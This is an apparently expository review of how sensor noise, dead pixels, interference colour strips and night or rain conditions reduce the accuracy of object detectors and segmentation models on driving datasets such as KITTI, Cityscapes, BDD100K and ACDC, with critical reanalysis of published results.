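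One row in Lee and colleagues' table seems to have a different baseline from the rest. The row for training on stylised images (photographs repainted with the textures of artworks) has a clean score of 36.3 and an mPC of 17.2. Michaelis and colleagues reported the same two figures for a detector trained on normal and stylised images together, so the row is probably theirs. Lee and colleagues conclude that stylising lowered the clean score. The score is 5.9 points below their own baseline of 42.2, but only 0.1 points below the baseline of 36.4 that Michaelis and colleagues used.

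Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, so these near-zero scores may not predict how a current detector would perform. But they show that a detector can have a respectable mPC and still fail almost completely under noise.

### Faint stripes and dead pixels on KITTI

Ceccarelli and Secci found much smaller losses from banding and dead pixels. They measured car detection on KITTI, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.7. They tested four single-camera detectors on 480 images and two stereo detectors, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, on 500 images with the fault in only one of the two cameras. On clean images, the six detectors had an AP between 86.5 and 89.9 for two-dimensional boxes.

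Neither dark-stripe pattern did much harm. The largest loss was about four points, from 88 to 84, for a detector built on the ResNet50 network. The largest loss from dead pixels was the same, for the same detector, with 500 black pixels scattered over the frame.

Some of this could be chance. SqueezeDet, another of the single-camera detectors, got its best score, 87.05, under one of the stripe patterns, compared with 86.49 on clean images. Disp R-CNN's score for three-dimensional boxes rose from 57.9 to 63.1 when one camera's picture had a black vertical line down the middle. Dead pixels are unlikely to help a detector, so a gain of five points suggests that the three-dimensional score, at least, is quite unstable on 500 images. Ceccarelli and Secci treat the small gains as fluctuations and the five-point gain as a partial exception.

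The number of affected pixels can explain why the dead-pixel result differs from the collapse under impulse noise. A KITTI frame has roughly 465,000 pixels, so 500 dead pixels are 0.1% of the frame. Impulse noise at level 1 replaces 3% of the colour values, which changes at least one value in about 9% of pixels, or about 80 times as many. Ceccarelli and Secci's range is more realistic for a sensor with defects.

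In *Python Image Failures*, the code that the two researchers published, the example scripts for 50 and 200 dead pixels place them in a regular grid and colour them red so that they are easy to see. The paper describes black pixels in random positions, so the scripts are worth checking before anyone repeats the dead-pixel test.

### An unclear noise scale

Gaussian noise lowered AP steadily as its standard deviation rose to 5. If that is on a scale of 0 to 255, even the strongest noise would be hard to see, so the steady loss would make the detectors very fragile.

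The paper gives reason to doubt that scale. Ceccarelli and Secci also tested their faults in a driving simulator, and they list noise with a standard deviation of 1 among the failures that "significantly modify the image", which noise of one grey level would not do.

The cause may be integer wrap-around, though this is a guess. If a program stores noise values as unsigned 8-bit numbers before adding them, a value of −1 becomes 255 and the pixel turns white. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the random values are −1 or lower, so the picture would fill with white and coloured dots. Running the published noise routine on a flat grey picture and measuring the result would settle the question. Until then, the KITTI noise curve shows that more noise reduces accuracy more, but it doesn't give a usable threshold in grey levels.

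### Colour strips from interference

Colour strips can harm detection far more than the faint stripes on KITTI. For *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) photographed a real road from a bridge. They collected 94 pairs of pictures taken in quick succession, with one picture in each pair disturbed by electromagnetic interference. They added 85 pairs from an earlier dataset of traffic pictures photographed on a monitor. At least three people labelled the persons, cars, trucks and buses in each set.

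The researchers tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOv8, and the transformer-based Co-DETR, first as trained on COCO and then after fine-tuning each on the undisturbed pictures. The scores are mean average precision in percent.

| Detector and images | COCO training only: clean, disturbed | Relative loss | After fine-tuning: clean, disturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, street | 16.0, 10.9 | 32% | 67.6, 50.5 | 25% |
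| Faster R-CNN, monitor | 25.4, 16.0 | 37% | 69.9, 42.8 | 39% |
| YOLOv8, street | 26.9, 21.0 | 22% | 68.0, 31.1 | 54% |
| YOLOv8, monitor | 28.5, 26.8 | 6% | 81.9, 37.3 | 54% |
| Co-DETR, street | 31.6, 26.8 | 15% | 90.3, 88.4 | 2% |
| Co-DETR, monitor | 32.4, 31.8 | 2% | 89.1, 87.7 | 2% |

The fine-tuned results are harder to trust because Zhang and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test scenes. If they fine-tuned on all the clean pictures, the clean scores come from training images, and each disturbed picture shows nearly the same vehicles in nearly the same places. A detector that had memorised the scenes could do well on the disturbed pictures without handling strips well in general. Co-DETR's loss on the street pictures fell from 15% before fine-tuning to 2% after it, which could reflect either resilience to strips or memorised scenes. Memorisation may also have exaggerated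 YOLOv8's loss of more than half by inflating its clean score.

The results before fine-tuning avoid this problem, but their clean scores are low. Their losses still range from 2% to 37%, so colour strips don't generally halve the score. They did halve it for the fine-tuned YOLOv8, and HybridNets lost 61% of its mAP50 in the driving test by Liao and colleagues.

### Missed and invented objects

Zhang and colleagues also counted missed objects and false detections. They removed by hand any errors they didn't attribute to the interference, so the counts depend partly on their judgement. The two sets of pictures together give these totals.

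| Detector | Missed, COCO training only | Invented, COCO training only | Missed, fine-tuned | Invented, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 146 | 92 | 74 | 9 |
| YOLOv8 | 223 | 50 | 186 | 39 |
| Co-DETR | 126 | 30 | 14 | 1 |

Overall, missed objects outnumber false detections for every detector. The only exception among the separate sets is Faster R-CNN on the monitor pictures before fine-tuning, with 63 false detections and 23 missed objects.

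The detectors also made different kinds of errors. The fine-tuned YOLOv8 detected 38 objects that were not there in the street pictures, and it labelled 34 of them as trucks. Zhang and colleagues examined a heat map of the image areas that influenced one of these predictions, and they suggest that the network mistook large discoloured areas for parts of a truck. Faster R-CNN mostly missed people and cars, which look small from a bridge. In the examples Zhang and colleagues inspected, its first stage proposed no region around several missed objects, so lowering the confidence threshold would not recover them.

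On the monitor pictures, mean average precision alone would have made the strips look almost harmless. YOLOv8 without fine-tuning lost only 1.7 points, but it missed at least one object or detected one that wasn't there in 87% of the disturbed pictures.

### Rainbow bands

The losses from the rainbow bands that Zhang and colleagues described in 2025 fall between these results. They photographed 93 street scenes displayed on a monitor, with and without the bands, and labelled six classes, including traffic lights.

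| Detector | mAP50 clean | mAP50 with bands | Relative loss | Recall clean | Recall with bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 0.775 | 0.632 | 18% | 0.719 | 0.513 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.797 | 0.684 | 14% | 0.750 | 0.555 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.820 | 0.672 | 18% | 0.774 | 0.607 |
| YOLO11n | 0.774 | 0.647 | 16% | 0.709 | 0.550 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.832 | 0.793 | 5% | 0.742 | 0.735 |
| DETR | 0.724 | 0.657 | 9% | 0.745 | 0.702 |

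The losses are larger, between 11% and 23%, when the score is averaged over the ten IoU thresholds. The remaining boxes may have fitted the objects less well, though missed objects also lower this score.

The paper doesn't count errors, but its precision and recall give an estimate if they pool all the classes. For every 100 real objects, YOLOv5nu missed 28 on clean pictures and 49 with the bands, while its false boxes rose from about 24 to 30. YOLOv8n's misses rose from 25 to 45, but its false boxes fell from about 27 to 13. The bands, like the strips, thus mainly made the detectors miss objects. A general drop in confidence could explain YOLOv8n's results, since fewer boxes, correct or false, would pass the threshold. Confirming that would require the confidence scores.

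### Why one kind of banding is mild and another severe

A strip of false colours differs from a faint dark stripe in at least four ways. It may have more contrast, it changes colours, it can break the outlines of objects, and it can cover more of the frame. None of the experiments above varies one of these while holding the other three constant, so the explanation has to come from comparing the experiments.

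The simplest possible explanation is the strength of the stripes. The stripes on KITTI were so faint that Ceccarelli and Secci printed only part of the example picture to make them visible. They didn't test stronger versions, so their result covers only faint banding. Strong dark stripes might do as much harm as coloured ones.

The size of the change in pixel values doesn't fully explain how much a detector loses. Michaelis and colleagues compared this size with the share of its clean score that Faster R-CNN kept on distorted versions of PASCAL VOC photographs. The correlation was weak, and the detector tended to keep more of its score under distortions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole picture but leave local detail in place, while impulse noise destroys that detail even though it alters few pixels.

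A colour strip also doesn't necessarily reduce the contrast between an object and its background. In the earlier example of a lost row, the car was red (200, 40, 40) and the road grey (120, 120, 120). With the usual greyscale weights of 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11 for red, green and blue, their brightnesses are 88 and 120. Inside the strip, the car becomes (80, 63, 64) and the road (240, 68, 192), with brightnesses of 68 and 133. The difference grows from 32 to 65 grey levels, so low brightness contrast would not explain why a detector missed this car. Other colours could give the opposite result.

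Colour change is a plausible cause, but the most direct test of it has a flaw. Ceccarelli and Secci removed the colours from the KITTI images, and AP dropped below 10% for the four single-camera detectors, which is surprisingly low given that every car kept its shape and shading. They describe multiplying the red, green and blue values by 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140. Unless the three products are then added to give a single grey value, a mid-grey pixel of (120, 120, 120) turns into a dark green of about (36, 70, 14). The published script does add them, but it produces one value per pixel instead of three, which a detector built for three may not handle correctly. Disp R-CNN failed to run on these images. The low scores could therefore come from darkness or file format rather than the missing colour.

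The rainbow bands are better evidence because they tint the picture without removing any rows, so every object keeps its place and shape. All six detectors still lost accuracy. However, the bands may change brightness as well as colour.

The effect of broken outlines comes closest to having a controlled test. Lost rows make the picture jump upward and break outlines, but the colour exchange by Liao and colleagues leaves every object in place. HybridNets still lost most of its mAP50, so a severe loss doesn't require the jump. In their check with 12 detectors, real and simulated strips also reduced detection performance by similar amounts, though that test could have missed a modest difference. These comparisons can't rule out an effect from the strips' upper and lower borders, which cut across objects with long false edges, because both real and simulated strips have them.

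Coverage clearly matters within one kind of distortion, since more strips affect more objects. But it can't be the whole explanation, because fog covers the entire frame and a detector still keeps 71% of its score. A tester could easily check the effect of coverage by scoring dense and sparse rainbow bands separately.

A tester could separate all four factors with one set of frames. The method is to choose the strip positions once and then make these versions of each frame:

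1. Colour only. Change the colours inside the strips as a lost row would, but restore each pixel's original brightness.
2. Brightness only. Apply the strip's change in brightness and keep the original colours.
3. Jump only. Delete two neighbouring raw rows at each position, so that the colours stay correct and the picture still moves up.
4. The full strip, made by deleting single rows from the raw image.

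Repeating each version with strips covering 10%, 30% and 60% of the frame would show how coverage affects detection accuracy. If the colour-only frames lower accuracy nearly as much as the full strips, the wrong colours are enough to explain the loss. The colour-only and brightness-only versions both keep the strip's borders, so a fifth version with softened borders would show how much the false edges contribute.

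### Comparing detector designs

Most of the comparisons in these tables are between detectors that differ in more than design, so they don't reliably rank the designs. In the rainbow experiment, Faster R-CNN lost 5% of its mAP50 and the YOLO detectors lost 14% to 18%. But Faster R-CNN had a very large backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, while the YOLO detectors were "nano" versions, the smallest of their families. Size, design or both could explain the difference in loss.

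Michaelis and colleagues' comparisons on COCO are cleaner because all the detectors below had the same training data. However, the scores average over all 15 distortions, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |
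| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 40.1 | 22.3 | 56% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64×4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 57% |

RetinaNet finds and classifies objects in one stage and Faster R-CNN in two, but with the same backbone they kept the same share of their clean scores on distorted images. Cascade R-CNN improves the later part of the network, which refines the boxes. Its clean score is close to that of Faster R-CNN with the smaller ResNeXt backbone, but its average score on distorted images (mPC) is 2.2 points lower. A better backbone therefore helped more against distortion than a better final stage did. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the later stages can't recover information once distortion has damaged the extracted features.

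The same pattern appears on Cityscapes-C, where Lee and colleagues tested YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 scored 34.6 on clean images and Faster R-CNN scored 42.2, and each kept about 36% of its clean score on corrupted images. This agreement is weaker evidence because the two detectors were trained with different data augmentation.

It is still unclear whether transformer detectors are more robust than conventional ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Co-DETR's transformer design may explain its resistance to colour strips, and it also had the smallest relative loss before fine-tuning. But it had the highest clean scores as well, which might reflect a stronger backbone or more training. DETR, the earlier transformer detector in the rainbow experiment, lost a larger share of its mAP50 than Faster R-CNN. A fair test would compare a transformer and a conventional detector with the same backbone,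 the same training images and similar clean scores, on street scenes new to both.

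## How much segmentation models lose

Segmentation models also lose most of their accuracy under strong noise, although the loss varies widely between models. Kamann and Rother provide the most detailed figures. They applied up to 19 distortions, mostly at five levels, to 3,949 validation images from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K (a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes), producing almost 400,000 test images. They mainly tested DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation model, which they trained on clean images with six backbones and in several variants, 102 models in all.

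### Noise on Cityscapes

The table gives mIoU in percent on Cityscapes, averaged over the three mildest noise levels. "Camera-like" is Kamann and Rother's noise model. The last column averages all five noise types in the study, which also include impulse noise and speckle noise (which grows in proportion to brightness).

| Model | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Camera-like | Mean of five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
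| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 26.9 | 12.7 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 30.9 | 17.1 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 13.2 | 16.3 | 39.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-41 | 77.8 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 48.6 | 29.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-65 | 78.4 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 46.5 | 26.9 |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 19.4 | 50.2 | 27.3 |
| ICNet | 65.9 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 17.0 |
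| FCN8s | 66.7 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 35.4 | 23.2 |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 35.9 | 24.4 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 32.4 | 21.7 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.7 | 13.9 |

On the five-type average, the models lost between 62% and 83% of their clean scores, even without the two strongest noise levels.

The camera-like noise looks much milder than Gaussian noise, partly because it was weaker. Averaged over the three levels, the signal-to-noise ratio on Cityscapes was 8.6 for impulse noise, 10.0 for Gaussian, 10.7 for shot, 13.8 for speckle and 17.8 for camera-like noise. Xception-71's scores follow the same order, at 10.8, 14.9, 19.4, 41.2 and 50.2. These results therefore can't establish that realistic noise is easier for a network than Gaussian noise of equal strength.

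Averaging over nearly all the distortions, Kamann and Rother conclude that DeepLabv3+ mostly becomes more robust as its accuracy on clean images rises. Under noise alone, the trend holds from MobileNet-V2 up to the Xception backbones, but not among the three Xceptions. Xception-41 has the lowest clean score of the three and the best average under noise.

Among the six other models, clean score and average noise score are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.83 for the six DeepLabv3+ backbones (1 would mean identical rankings). GSCNN has the highest clean score in the study but does worst under Gaussian noise. It has a separate branch that traces object outlines, and noise may fill that branch with false edges, though nobody tested this explanation. Most of these six models were public versions trained differently, which could account for some of the differences.

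### Effects of individual design choices

To separate the effects of design and training, Kamann and Rother changed one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained it. They made five changes:

- They replaced atrous convolutions in the backbone with ordinary ones. An atrous convolution is a filter that skips positions, so it covers a wider area with the same number of weights. A 3×3 filter with a spacing of 6 spans 13 positions instead of 3.
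- They removed atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), a module that runs three such filters side by side, with spacings of 6, 12 and 18, to capture objects of different sizes.
- They replaced ASPP with a Dense Prediction Cell, a module that other researchers had found with an automated search for the best accuracy on clean images.
- They removed the long-range link, which passes early, detailed features directly to the output stage.
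- They added global average pooling, which summarises the whole image in one set of values.

The next table shows how many points each change added to or subtracted from the average mIoU over the five noise types on Cityscapes. The averages come from the published scores for each noise type.

| Change | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Xception-41 | Xception-65 | Xception-71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
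| No atrous convolutions | +0.1 | −4.2 | −5.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −7.2 |
| No ASPP | +2.0 | +2.8 | −5.0 | −2.9 | −2.6 | +0.7 |
| Dense Prediction Cell | −1.5 | +3.3 | −1.8 | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| No long-range link | −2.1 | +1.8 | −5.4 | +4.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Global average pooling | +5.0 | +0.6 | −5.6 | +0.6 | +2.6 | −4.4 |

The Dense Prediction Cell has the most consistent effect, reducing robustness on five of the six backbones. On Xception-71, it raised the clean score from 78.6 to 78.8 but cut the average score under noise from 27.3 to 19.2, so choosing by clean score alone would favor the less robust model.

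Kamann and Rother suggest two reasons. The search optimized only for accuracy on clean images, so the design may have overfitted to them. The cell also begins with a single filter with small spacing, whereas ASPP applies three spacings at once, so the cell may learn less about objects at different scales. They also note that the search used Xception-71, which would be consistent with the large loss on that backbone.

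The other rows are harder to interpret. All five changes hurt ResNet-101, while four of the five helped ResNet-50. It seems unlikely that so many unrelated parts would have opposite effects in two sizes of the same network. A simpler explanation is that training happened to leave the unmodified ResNet-101 unusually robust and the unmodified ResNet-50 unusually fragile.

The study can't rule out that some of these effects come from chance differences between training runs. Kamann and Rother report a standard deviation of 0.2 points or less for the noise scores, but they trained only one model on Cityscapes for each of the 36 combinations of backbone and design, so that figure doesn't include variation between runs. Training each model several times with different random seeds would show which effects are real. The effects also depend on the dataset. On ADE20K, most design changes other than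 removing ASPP made hardly any difference to robustness.

### Whether the early ranking still holds

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests 76 segmentation models, including transformer-based designs that appeared after Kamann and Rother's study. Its main ranking uses each model's worst mIoU over 15 distortions at level 3. On this measure, models with transformer backbones did clearly better than those with convolutional ones. The older DeepLabV3 did poorly, and InternImage did best but still lost a lot of accuracy.

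The team ran Mask2Former with both ResNet and Swin transformer backbones, which allows a closer comparison because the rest of the model stays the same. InternImage is weaker evidence for transformers because its designers built it on a flexible form of convolution, although the team counts it among the transformer backbones.

The benchmark only partly supports the earlier link between clean accuracy and robustness. Its summary table lists the correlation as strong, but the main text reports "some correlation", with DeepLabV3 as an exception. The number of parameters predicted robustness only moderately well. Among the 61 detectors, which the team tested on everyday photographs, robustness correlated strongly with clean accuracy. Transformer backbones again did better, though one convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, came close.

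This ranking may not hold for noisy street scenes. The main analysis uses ADE20K, where worst-case scores correlate only weakly with those on Cityscapes, and the worst-case score may come from a distortion other than noise. The Cityscapes results for each noise type, published as graphs, show a weak tendency for larger models to do better.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also compares synthetic distortions with real adverse conditions. Models trained on Cityscapes that scored well on average across the synthetic distortions also tended to score well on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. The team concludes that synthetic images can stand in for real ones. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but a correlation doesn't show that the losses are equally large on both, and ACDC wasn't designed to isolate sensor noise.

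The broad trend holds, with many exceptions. The newer benchmark doesn't include the Xception backbones, so the top of the early ranking remains unchecked.

### Large pretrained models on noisy street scenes

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested larger pretrained models on driving images. Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel a class and separates countable objects, so two overlapping parked cars become two regions. The researchers applied 19 degradation factors to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, most of them at three levels. The factors cover darkness and strong light, weather, dirt and drops on the lens, ISP failures, four kinds of sensor noise, and blur.

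The score is panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted region counts as a match if its IoU with a true region is above 0.5, and then:

PQ = (average IoU of the matches) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

Suppose a frame has ten cars and the model returns eight car regions, six of which match with an average IoU of 0.8. The second factor is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67, so PQ is 0.53. A missed distant car lowers the score as much as a missed nearby one, so PQ penalizes errors on small objects more than mIoU does.

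OneFormer, a transformer-based model, was the most robust. Wang and colleagues ran it with a Swin transformer backbone and with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. The table orders their Poisson and Gaussian noise results by typical error size. These sizes follow from the software settings and would be smaller if the researchers added the noise before shrinking the frames to 1024×512 pixels.

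| Noise | Typical error, grey levels | PQ, Swin-L | PQ, ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| Poisson, level 1 | about 5 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Poisson, level 2 | about 10 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Poisson, level 3 | about 15 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| Gaussian, level 1 | 20 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian, level 2 | 46 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| Gaussian, level 3 | 97 | 7.4 | 11.5 |

Gaussian and Poisson noise form one smooth curve when loss is plotted against noise strength. Wang and colleagues single out Gaussian noise as one of the most damaging factors, but their strongest Poisson noise was weaker than their mildest Gaussian noise. The curve also covers noise below 20 grey levels, which Cityscapes-C leaves out. It shows no safe threshold, since OneFormer had already lost 9% to 11% of its clean score at about 5 grey levels.

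At 20 grey levels, OneFormer had lost about 30% of its PQ, whereas the Faster R-CNN detector in the previous section had lost at least 93% of its AP. This gap doesn't show that segmentation is the more robust task, because OneFormer is a newer and much larger model, and 11 of the 19 Cityscapes classes are regions, such as road and sky, that PQ doesn't divide into objects.

The uniform-noise results don't fit the curve. At a stated standard deviation of 75 grey levels, the Swin version still scored 47.4, which corresponds to an error of about 17 in the table. The actual noise was probably much weaker than stated.

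In one clear case, the benchmark also shows that clean accuracy fails to predict robustness. Wang and colleagues list clean scores of 62.8 for EfficientPS and 63.0 for Panoptic-DeepLab, both convolutional models with 41 to 47 million parameters. At the mildest level of the four sensor noises, EfficientPS averaged 28.1, Panoptic-DeepLab 14.6, and OneFormer 55.7.

Size, pretraining and newer design could each explain OneFormer's lead. It has 220 to 372 million parameters, more than four times as many as either of the other two models. Wang and colleagues credit its transformer-based backbones, but in their own results its convolutional ConvNeXt version beat its Swin version at every level of Gaussian noise. The newest segmentation models in both benchmarks date from 2023, so neither includes later ones.

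### Whether image quality predicts the loss

A tester could save a lot of computing time if a simple image measurement predicted the loss in accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared eight image-quality indexes with PQ. Six of them compare the distorted image with a clean one, while NIQE and BRISQUE need only the distorted image. The table gives the absolute value of each index's linear correlation with PQ, where 1 is perfect.

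| Index | What it measures | EfficientPS | OneFormer, ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-SSIM | Similarity of structure, using wavelets | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LPIPS | Difference between neural-network features | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SSIM | Similarity of local structure | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| FID | Distance between two sets of images in feature space | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| FSIM | Similarity of edges and other features | 0.92 | 0.97 |
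| PSNR | Average pixel error | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| BRISQUE | Naturalness | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| NIQE | Naturalness | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CW-SSIM and LPIPS can predict how well a network will perform. The correlations support this less than they appear to, because they are averages of separate correlations for each degradation factor. The rank correlations in the same table are all multiples of 1/30, as expected if they were averaged over 15 factors with three levels each. With only three points per factor, a high correlation mostly confirms that stronger distortion lowers both image quality and accuracy.

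A useful index would also have to indicate about the same loss for every distortion, for example at a CW-SSIM of 0.7 from either noise or fog. PSNR fails this requirement, since strong light gave the lowest PSNR of any factor at the upper two levels, yet OneFormer with the Swin backbone kept 93% of its clean PQ at the strongest level. To check the other indexes, a tester could fit the relation between index and score on all distortions but one, predict the losses for the one left out, and repeat this for each distortion.

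### Small classes and false regions

The average scores imply that most classes do very badly under strong noise. Xception-71's mIoU under Gaussian noise is 14.9% across the 19 scored Cityscapes classes, so its class IoUs add up to 283 points. At most five classes can have an IoU above 50%. If road and sky each had an IoU of 90%, the other 17 classes would average 6%.

Thin objects are vulnerable because nearly all their pixels lie close to an edge. If a model loses 2 pixels along each side of a pole 6 pixels wide, the pole's IoU falls to 0.33. The same error on a road 600 pixels wide leaves an IoU of 0.99.

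False regions in large, flat areas can also greatly lower the score of a small class. Suppose road and sky together cover 1,000,000 pixels of a frame and traffic signs cover 10,000. If the model labels every sign correctly but also marks 1% of the road and sky as signs, the IoU for signs drops to 0.5, while road and sky lose only 1% of their pixels.

Texture may explain why noise creates such regions. Kamann and Rother observe that distortions that damage texture, such as noise, snow and JPEG compression, tend to do more harm than those that leave much of it intact. They cite earlier work in which image classifiers relied more on local texture than on object shape. Smooth asphalt and clear sky have little texture of their own, so noise may supply most of what the network detects there.

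Their most specific evidence on classes comes from blurred images. In one Cityscapes frame, the Xception-71 model labelled riders as persons and large areas of road as sidewalk. It was also more likely to miss distant people. Noise might cause different errors, but the road example shows that even a large class can be mislabelled.

mIoU can also exaggerate a mistake. If riders cover 10,000 pixels, persons cover 90,000, and the model labels all of them as persons, the IoU is 0 for riders and 0.9 for persons. The model has still marked every one of them as human. A confusion matrix, which counts how many pixels of each true class received each label, separates this error from the far worse one of labelling riders as road.

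### Why drivable-area scores fall less than detection scores

When Liao and colleagues added severe colour strips to images of city streets, HybridNets lost 61% of its detection mAP50 but only 12% of its drivable-area mIoU. Both outputs come from the same network, so the difference must come from the tasks, the scores or how the strips affect roads. The difference has at least four likely causes.

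Part of the difference comes from how mIoU is calculated. The earlier frame has 1,280 × 720 pixels, 300,000 of them road. If the mIoU averages road and background, and the model's only error is to miss road, a fall from 0.897 to 0.789 means that the missed share of the road rises from 14% to 30%. The missed area about doubles, but the correctly labeled background keeps the average high.

Segmentation and detection scores also differ in how they count partial success. A segmentation model gets credit for every correct pixel, so it can miss a third of the road and still get credit for the rest, but at a threshold of 0.5, a detector gets no credit for a box with an IoU of 0.49. A detector also has many separate objects it can miss, whereas the road is usually one large region.

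The road's position is also easy to guess, because the road nearly always fills the lower middle of the frame. A model could therefore mark roughly the right area with very little information from the image. Testers can measure this advantage by scoring one fixed mask, such as the average road area in the training images, on every test frame. If the mask scores 0.70, a model that scores 0.79 on distorted frames is only 0.09 better than a guess that ignores the image.

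Finally, the simulated strips were probably too gentle on roads, because exchanging colour values on a finished frame leaves neutral grey unchanged.

The smaller loss therefore doesn't make segmentation the safer task. In full segmentation, Xception-71 lost 81% of its mIoU under the three mildest levels of Gaussian noise. A high drivable-area score can also hide a serious error. A pedestrian 20 metres away might cover 2,000 pixels, so marking the pedestrian as road would lower the road's IoU by less than 1%. For a fairer comparison, a tester can check, for each pedestrian in the distorted frames, whether the detector found the person and whether the segmentation model marked the person as drivable road.

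## Comparing night, rain, city streets and highways

A detector may score lower at night because the scene is harder to make out, because the camera's picture is noisier, or both. A comparison of driving conditions can therefore ask three different things:

- whether the condition lowers the clean score, for example because headlights cause glare;
- whether an added distortion costs more there, so that the same colour strips do more harm to a night frame than to a day frame;
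- whether the camera itself produces more distortion there, as it does when a dark scene makes it raise the gain.

These comparisons need different data. Each image in BDD100K has tags for weather, road type and time of day, as Yu and colleagues describe. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected street images in fog, rain and snow and at night, and matched each to a picture of the same place in clear daylight. LOD, a set of 2,230 raw images described in *FreqAdapt*, includes long and short exposures of the same scenes. ROD has 4,053 raw driving scenes by day and 12,036 at night, according to *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*.

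| Dataset | Does the condition lower the clean score? | Does an added distortion cost more there? | Does the camera produce more distortion there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Yes, but traffic and roads differ too | Yes, if the tester adds the distortion | No, the camera has already processed the frames |
| ACDC | Partly, since the original labels cover only the adverse frames | Yes, for segmentation | No, for the same reason |
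| LOD | Yes, for light level | Yes | Yes, but many of the objects are indoor ones |
| ROD | Yes, for day and night | Yes | Yes, but the day and night scenes differ |

### How much night and rain lower the clean score

ACDC has 4,006 labelled images from Switzerland, about 1,000 for each condition. Each recording contains only one adverse condition, so the foggy images show dry daytime roads. The table gives mIoU in percent for two segmentation models.

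| Model and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes only | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepLabv3+, all ACDC conditions | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes only | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet, all ACDC conditions | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Night scores lowest in every row, but training on adverse conditions cuts the gap between night and rain by about half, from 25 points to 13 for DeepLabv3+ and from 24 to 12 for HRNet. About half of the original gap therefore arose because the models had not been trained on such images, not because noise had destroyed information.

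Part of the remaining gap lies in areas that people couldn't identify from the image alone either. The annotators first labelled each adverse image by itself, then corrected the labels using the video and the matching daylight picture. Sakaridis and colleagues also calculated a score that gives a model credit for flagging the areas that needed this help. With perfect flags, the score for a DeepLabv3+ trained only on night images rises from 59.2 to 67.1, and the score for one trained only on rain images rises from 73.5 to 75.0. Darkness, glare and noise could all have made those areas unreadable.

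Night is still the hardest condition for newer models. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.1% over all ACDC conditions but only 55% to 56% at night. It also measures how closely the differences between clear and degraded images correlate across colour channels, and finds a correlation above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but about 0.5 for night. Sensor noise would lower this correlation because it is largely independent in each channel, but coloured street lamps would lower it too.

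ACDC's camera was outside the windscreen at night and in clear daylight, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Its night and rain images therefore also differ in whether they were taken through glass.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained on clear daytime BDD100K images on ACDC. Pedestrian scores were 0.46 to 0.58 in fog and snow, but 0.31 to 0.42 in rain and at night. Truck scores were 0.54 to 0.66 in fog and as low as 0.06 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues found a similar drop in segmentation, where the night model had an IoU of 8% for trucks and the other three models had 62% to 69%. Since truck results were poor at night for both tasks on the same dataset, the night images may contain only a few, unusually difficult trucks. Counting the trucks would be a quick way to check whether there are only a few.

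Night doesn't lower every score. In *WILDS* (2020), a model that only had to identify which kinds of object were present did slightly better on BDD100K's non-daytime images than on a mix of daytime and non-daytime images. The paper's explanation is that recognising tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a dark car.

### What the condition labels hide

In BDD100K's validation set, 61% of the "clear" images were taken at night (3,274 of 5,346), compared with 39% of the rainy ones (286 of 738), according to Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. A comparison of clear and rainy images that doesn't account for this difference is partly a comparison of night and day.

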